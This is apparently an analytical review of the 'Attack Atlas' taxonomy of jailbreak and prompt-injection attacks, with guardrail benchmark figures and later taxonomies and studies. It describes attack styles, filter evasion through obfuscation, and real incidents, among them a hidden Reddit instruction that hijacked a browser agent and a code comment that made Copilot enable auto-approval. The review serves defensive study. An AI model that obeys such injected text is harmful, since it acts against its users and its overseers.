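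| Gandalf | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| ToxicChat (new to BERT) | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Malicious Instruct (new to BERT) | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| *Harmless prompts* | | | | | |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| XSTest (harmless part) | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

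Llama-Guard 2 caught 98% of plain harmful requests but only 3% of jailbreak prompts, and Azure's service did nearly the reverse. Anyone who tested either one on a single dataset could have concluded that it was excellent or useless, depending on the dataset.

BERT did well on most attacks with a fraction of the computing power, but it flagged 29% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are edge cases that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Rawat and colleagues suggest that larger models handle these prompts better because they have had more extensive training. Llama-Guard 2 fits this explanation, since it flagged 75% of XSTest's harmful prompts and none of its harmless ones. Azure flagged none of the prompts in either group, so its perfect score on the harmless ones means little.

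### The cost of false alarms

Because most prompts an application receives are harmless, a guardrail with a false positive rate of even a few per cent can block far more harmless prompts than attacks. Suppose 100 of 100,000 prompts are attacks. Llama-Guard 2 caught 85% of one set of machine-generated harmful requests and flagged 1% of Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. At those rates, it would catch 85 attacks and block 999 harmless prompts. SmoothLLM's rates on the same datasets were 82% and 8%, so it would catch 82 attacks and block 7,992 harmless prompts.

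In general, if a share $\pi$ of prompts are attacks, the share of blocked prompts that really are attacks is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f},$$

where $t$ is now the guardrail's true positive rate and $f$ its false positive rate. This comes to about 8% for Llama-Guard 2 and 1% for SmoothLLM. The two guardrails look almost the same on attacks, but one would annoy eight times as many legitimate users.

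The experiment used at most 200 prompts per dataset, which is too few to measure such low rates precisely. A rate of 1% is about two prompts in 200, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1% to 3.6%. For Llama-Guard 2, the number of blocked harmless prompts could therefore be from about 120 to 3,600.

### Weaknesses of the experiment

The comparison favours BERT, which was trained on data from ten of the twelve attack sets. A random split puts similar prompts in the training and test portions, especially when they come from the same template or list of requests. BERT also beat the other defences on the two sets it had not seen, which is fairer evidence. But one of those sets, Malicious Instruct, consists of direct instructions, and BERT had been trained on several other sets in that style. A harder test would exclude a whole style from the training data.

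Both unseen sets also contain attacks. Rawat and colleagues tested BERT's false positives only on sources it had trained on, so its rates of 0.00 to 0.02 on ordinary harmless prompts may be optimistic. Its rate of 0.29 on XSTest is more worrying because BERT had seen other prompts from that dataset. The exact figure is uncertain, though, because the test sample may have been small. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark by much the same team, lists 450 prompts in XSTest. If the 2024 version was the same size, its test portion had about 90 prompts, including the harmful ones.

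The experiment is also narrower than Rawat and colleagues recommend. As in the similarity comparison, no dataset is devoted to encoded interactions or context overload, although ToxicChat, which they label as having multiple styles, may include some examples. They don't test any guardrail inside an application, so the datasets' labels determine what counts as an attack, regardless of the application's purpose.

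The paper's text and table disagree in two places. The text gives Vicuna's range as 0.24 to 0.97, but the table has 0.14 for one set of social hacking prompts and 0.01 for GCG. The text also mentions three general-purpose detectors besides BERT, while the table lists four.

A more serious problem is that the experiment scores tools with different jobs on one scale. Zizzo and colleagues used the part of Azure's service that detects jailbreaks. If the 2024 experiment did too, Azure's near-zero score on plain harmful requests isn't a failure, because those requests contain no jailbreak. Llama Guard, by contrast, is meant to catch such requests. Vicuna's refusals measure whether an attack failed, which Rawat and colleagues distinguish from recognising an attempt. Zizzo and colleagues detected those refusals by keyword, a method the 2024 paper had criticised. The 2024 paper doesn't explain how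 it scored refusals.

The same figures give good reason to combine guardrails. Going by the published rates, an application that blocked any prompt flagged by either Azure's service or Llama-Guard 2 would catch at least 75% of the prompts in ten of the twelve attack sets, and would block at most about 3% of any harmless set. Rawat and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it is better evidence than the ranking of individual tools for their view that different attacks need different defences.

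### Recommendations

Rawat and colleagues conclude that academic work and practice have diverged. Researchers study elaborate attacks and defences, while practitioners with limited budgets worry more about likely, severe attacks that take little effort. They recommend basing threat models on real-world attacks, and designing tools and benchmarks around those attacks and realistic budgets. They also recommend pairing classifications of harm, which vary by domain, with a security taxonomy, and offer the atlas as a starting point.

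The paper has no data on how often each style of attack occurs, so a practitioner who follows this advice has to find that out from other sources or from the application's own logs. The experiment suggests that the effort is worthwhile, because Llama-Guard 2 had its two lowest scores, 3% and 15%, on datasets that draw on real use. These were the jailbreak prompts, which researchers collected in the wild, and ToxicChat, which comes from real conversations with a chatbot.

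## How the paper was used and judged, 2025 to 2026

### A larger guardrail benchmark

In February 2025, ten of the thirteen researchers behind *Attack Atlas* published a larger test of guardrails. Zizzo and colleagues ran 15 defences, including four classifiers they had trained themselves, on two sets of prompts. The first set came from the same datasets as the classifiers' training data. The second, with 376 attacks and 10,327 harmless prompts, was out of distribution for those classifiers.

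Of the four, DeBERTa, a small language model related to BERT, was the best at catching new attacks. Its recall fell only from 0.963 on the first set to 0.91 on the second. But its precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks, fell from 0.978 to 0.533. From these rates, I estimate that DeBERTa raised about 1,780 correct flags and 40 false ones on the first set, and about 340 correct and 300 false ones on the second.

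Attacks were rarer in the second set, which explains part of the fall. If a test has $A$ attacks and $H$ harmless prompts, and $t$ and $f$ are again the guardrail's true and false positive rates, then

$$\frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{false flags}} = \frac{A}{H} \times \frac{t}{f}.$$

This ratio fell from about 44 to 1.1, a factor of 39. Attacks were 5.3 times rarer relative to harmless prompts, and DeBERTa's false positive rate rose 6.9-fold, from about 0.4% to 2.9%. A small drop in recall accounts for the rest. Precision would still have been about 0.89 if only the mix of prompts had changed, and about 0.86 if only the error rates had changed. The two effects multiply, so together they made nearly half of DeBERTa's flags false.

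BERT's false positive rate rose similarly, to about 3%, which confirms that its very low rates on familiar harmless prompts in the 2024 experiment were optimistic.

Even so, the small classifiers compared well with larger tools. Granite Guardian, IBM's guardrail, caught 94.4% of the attacks in the second set, but its false positive rate works out to about 5.2%. It also needed 16 GB of memory and nearly a second per prompt, while DeBERTa needed 0.4 GB and a fiftieth of the time. Llama-Guard 2 caught only about half the attacks.

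Zizzo and colleagues conclude that either the public datasets represent the variety of jailbreaks well enough, in which case simple classifiers can compete with guardrails built on large language models and need only a fraction of the resources, or those guardrails generalise better and researchers lack the data to show it.

The benchmark results could reflect either a good lightweight guardrail or an easy test. The test may well have been easy, because the new attacks came from new sources but were mostly of familiar kinds. Two of the four attack datasets in the second set contain role-play jailbreaks that people had shared online, and the training data already included hundreds of jailbreaks from forums and websites. A third dataset consists of harmful instructions similar to those in AdvBench.

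Some of the published figures are also unreliable. Azure's results are identical on the two sets, with a recall of 0.585, but its recall on the combined data is 0.264. OpenAI's moderation tool has a recall of 0.171 and 0.074 on the separate sets but 0.845 on the combined data. Recall on the combined data has to lie between the recalls on the separate sets, so these rows can't be used for comparison.

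### Uptake at IBM

The benchmark continues the 2024 paper's argument about testing on many kinds of attack but doesn't use its taxonomy. Zizzo and colleagues instead label their datasets with terms such as "question", "role playing" and "toxic behavior". They don't cite *Attack Atlas*, although all ten of them helped write it.

*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) organises that guardrail around types of risk, drawing on IBM's AI Risk Atlas, a broader catalogue that is easy to confuse with *Attack Atlas*. Jailbreaking is one of ten risks on its list, alongside others such as violence, profanity and answers that the source documents don't support. When the guardrail detects a jailbreak, it therefore doesn't identify the attack's style. Granite Guardian also accepts risks that users define, so a team could try writing a definition for each of the five styles.

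Padhi and colleagues had three people label each prompt in part of their training data. Agreement was lowest for jailbreaking, at 0.725, compared with 0.817 to 0.894 for the other categories. This suggests that people find attacks harder to label than harms, even when they don't have to distinguish between attack styles.

IBM's online catalogue of risks shares some attack names with the paper, but the overlap doesn't show which text influenced the other. Some of the same researchers also worked on MAD-MAX, an automated red-teaming method that combines attack strategies.

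### An outside comparison

In October 2026, Damianakis and Psounis, who are outside IBM, published a detailed comparison of their own taxonomy, PIAtlas, with 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes. They consider *Attack Atlas* one of the four closest to theirs because it classifies attacks by the prompt alone. They object that none of the four covers agents (models that can act through tools such as a browser or an email account) and that three, including *Attack Atlas*, have overlapping categories.

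PIAtlas starts from the question of what an attacker can change while the request stays the same. Damianakis and Psounis arrive at six classes:

- **Instruction manipulation** changes the command itself, for instance by adding an order to disregard earlier ones.
- **Structural spoofing** imitates the format of trusted text, such as the marker at the end of a system prompt.
- **Obfuscation** disguises the wording.
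- **Social engineering** gives the model a reason to comply.
- **Scenario framing** puts the model in a different role or world.
- **Output coercion** restricts the form of the reply.

They then assigned each part of the atlas to these classes:

| Style in the atlas | Main class in PIAtlas | Sub-types that belong elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Direct instructions | Instruction manipulation | None |
| Encoded interactions | Obfuscation or output coercion | Nesting (instruction manipulation) |
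| Social hacking | Social engineering or scenario framing | Embedded conversation (structural spoofing); leading response (output coercion); orders to ignore instructions and detailed instructions (instruction manipulation) |
| Context overload | Obfuscation, structural spoofing or instruction manipulation | None |
| Specialized tokens | Obfuscation | None |

Damianakis and Psounis spread social hacking across five of the six classes. This matters for defence because a check on how replies begin might stop a leading response but would not stop an appeal to sympathy. The remapping also confirms the problem with surrogate modality, which they assign to obfuscation if the request is written as data or code, and to output coercion if the reply must be written that way.

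Structural spoofing in PIAtlas also clearly covers the fake marker in the 2024 paper's example of a direct injection. That marker fits none of the sub-types in Attack Atlas.

PIAtlas has weaknesses of its own. It counts a plain command as instruction manipulation, so 99% of the templates from published benchmarks carry that label, and the label does little to tell them apart. Claude Opus 5.5 did the labelling, and only the first author checked it, on a sample of 300. Claude and the first author agreed well on classes but gave the same full set of finer techniques to only 56% of the records. Like Rawat and colleagues, Damianakis and Psounis don't report whether two people would sort the same prompts the same way. They also chose the properties on which they compared the schemes, and their own scheme has all of them.

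Their approach to combinations is better, though, because they label pieces of a prompt, so one attack can have several labels. In a sample from a contest against live defences, about three quarters of the attacks belonged to three or more classes. The atlas would probably put most of these under "mixed technique".

### Evidence on which attacks are likely

The collection behind PIAtlas allows a partial test of Rawat and colleagues' advice to put likely and severe attacks first.

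Thirteen publicly disclosed attacks on real products from 2024 to 2026 offer the best support. None needed more than three of the taxonomy's six classes, and four used instruction manipulation alone. The main form of only one attack relied on obfuscation, and none used a string generated by an optimiser such as GCG. A team that had thoroughly tested simple instructions everywhere its application reads text would have been well prepared for most of these attacks.

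But the wording was often less clever than the rest of the attack. In an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser, researchers hid a plain instruction behind a spoiler tag on Reddit, where the browser's agent read it. In an attack on GitHub Copilot, an instruction in a code comment got the agent to switch on automatic approval of its own actions. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that the decisive trick in many incidents was how the text reached the model or how the data got out. The atlas excludes both by design, so a team that ranked only the five styles by likelihood could miss what made these attacks severe.

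The thirteen cases also came from security researchers and companies reporting flaws in products, so, like Microsoft's experience, they are a limited guide to what criminals try.

The strongest evidence against a simple ranking comes from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people wrote emails to manipulate a simulated assistant and revised them against its defences. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,000 of the contest's templates and 4,663 from published benchmarks:

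| Class | Contest | Published benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Structural spoofing | 76% | 35% |
| Obfuscation | 69% | 5% |
| Social engineering | 67% | 29% |
| Scenario framing | 4% | 14% |

Correcting for labelling errors changes the obfuscation figures only slightly, to 63% and 5%. One large benchmark with almost no obfuscation supplies over 40% of the published templates, but without it the share of published templates that use obfuscation would still be only about 9%.

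So how likely an attack is depends on the defence. A team that studied the logs of an unprotected application might see little obfuscation and install a filter for attacks written in plain English. Once the filter worked, attackers would disguise their text, and the team's priorities would be out of date. The contest results also make the second alternative in Zizzo and colleagues' conclusion more plausible, since public data seem to lack much of what people write when a guardrail blocks them.

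I would not read much into the exact percentages. They come from a single contest about email, and the sample over-represents messages that got the assistant to act. They also count attempts, and few submissions to the contest succeeded. "Obfuscation" here is broader than the atlas's encoded interactions because it includes rewording, foreign languages and distracting text. Most of these methods take little effort, which fits the 2024 claim that attackers prefer simple tools. The contest undermines the idea that a team can set its priorities once and not revisit them.

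In a smaller study, *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), 48 students at Sapienza University of Rome attacked Minerva, a small model trained on Italian and English. Their attacks succeeded in 185 of 1,364 conversations, or 13.6%. Encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate of the seven families of attack, at 9.4%. Together with the contest, this suggests that disguising a request helps mainly when there is a filter to get past, although the two studies measured different things.

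Ready-made triggers that earlier researchers had found by automatic search had the highest success rate, 23.5%. This is only 12 successes in 51 conversations against a weak model, so the true rate could easily be 15% or 35%. Still, none of the students had to compute a gradient, which shows how easy a difficult attack can become once someone has published it.

Benchmarks also remain narrow. Damianakis and Psounis found that four common tests of agents, AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ASB and AgentDyn, each cover only two to four of the six classes, and none includes scenario framing. The 2024 paper's criticism of narrow sets of harmful goals now also applies to how attacks on agents are constructed, and a good score on one of these tests is little evidence of how an agent handles the classes the test leaves out.

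### Agents, conversations and whole systems

The atlas's lack of coverage for agents is partly due to terminology. Damianakis and Psounis, who also ignore where an attacker plants an instruction, regard poisoned tool descriptions and messages between agents as new channels for familiar constructions. By that reasoning, the atlas could classify many attacks on agents, but it would still need new sub-types for text that imitates a tool's output or the agent's own reasoning, as the text in one of the thirteen incidents did.

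A more basic limit is that the taxonomy covers only single-turn attacks. In the Sapienza study, the students sometimes spread a harmful request over a conversation, starting with innocent questions. Used alone, this technique worked in 12 of 36 cases, well above the overall rate. Each message may look like a harmless direct instruction, so labelling the messages one at a time would miss the attack. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* also describes multi-turn strategies as highly effective against a wide range of models.

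Microsoft's team also records more about each attack than the atlas does: the system, the person behind the attack, the techniques, the weakness they exploit and the impact. The atlas's five styles would fit into this scheme as one way of describing a technique.

Two of Microsoft's cases show why the other fields matter. In one, a model that reads text and images usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often complied when the testers put the instructions in a picture. A classification based on wording alone would miss this difference. In the other, the testers used a malicious video file to attack an outdated software component in a video-processing application. This attack had no prompt to classify, but the flaw could have given an attacker access to internal resources.

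The team also tests how systems fail people who mean no harm, such as a chatbot user in distress. It argues that harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when an attacker works to get it. An attack taxonomy can't help much with such cases, and a red team that used the atlas as its whole test plan would leave them out.

By October 2026, standard guidance had also moved towards testing whole systems. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, covers models, applications, agents and interfaces that use images or sound. It divides red teaming into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The atlas would be most useful in the exploitation phase, as a checklist of prompts to try. In the earlier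 phases, a team would work out what its application is for and who might attack it, which Rawat and colleagues wanted practitioners to do first.

### Whether a taxonomy helps defenders

Giarrusso and colleagues tested whether a taxonomy improves jailbreak detection. They used their own, which Damianakis and Psounis also place among the four closest to PIAtlas. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 conversations in which a jailbreak had succeeded and asked it to name the technique or answer "benign", both with and without the taxonomy in its instructions.

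With the taxonomy, GPT-5 detected attacks in 71 conversations (78.0%), up from 60 (65.9%) without it. It caught 13 attacks only with the taxonomy and two only without it. If the conversations were independent, chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. They weren't fully independent, because the same students produced many of them, but the improvement is probably real for this set of attacks.

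It is much less clear whether the taxonomy would make a better guardrail. All 91 conversations were attacks, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. A long list of jailbreak techniques may simply make GPT-5 more suspicious, so that it also flags more harmless role-play. Giarrusso and colleagues had also refined their taxonomy using attacks from the same exercise, which gave it an advantage it wouldn't have on new attacks.

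In a second test, GPT-5 had to identify the techniques that were about to succeed. With the taxonomy, its average recall for the seven broad families rose only from 0.22 to 0.26. The taxonomy helped GPT-5 notice that something was wrong, but it still missed most of the labels the researchers had assigned. This is a discouraging result for using a taxonomy to choose a different defence for each style of attack, as Rawat and colleagues' case for tailored guardrails might suggest.

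The experiment provides no direct evidence about the five styles, because Giarrusso and colleagues neither used nor cited *Attack Atlas*. A fair test would give the same detector the atlas, a rival taxonomy, or equally long instructions with no taxonomy, and compare the results on new attacks and many harmless prompts.
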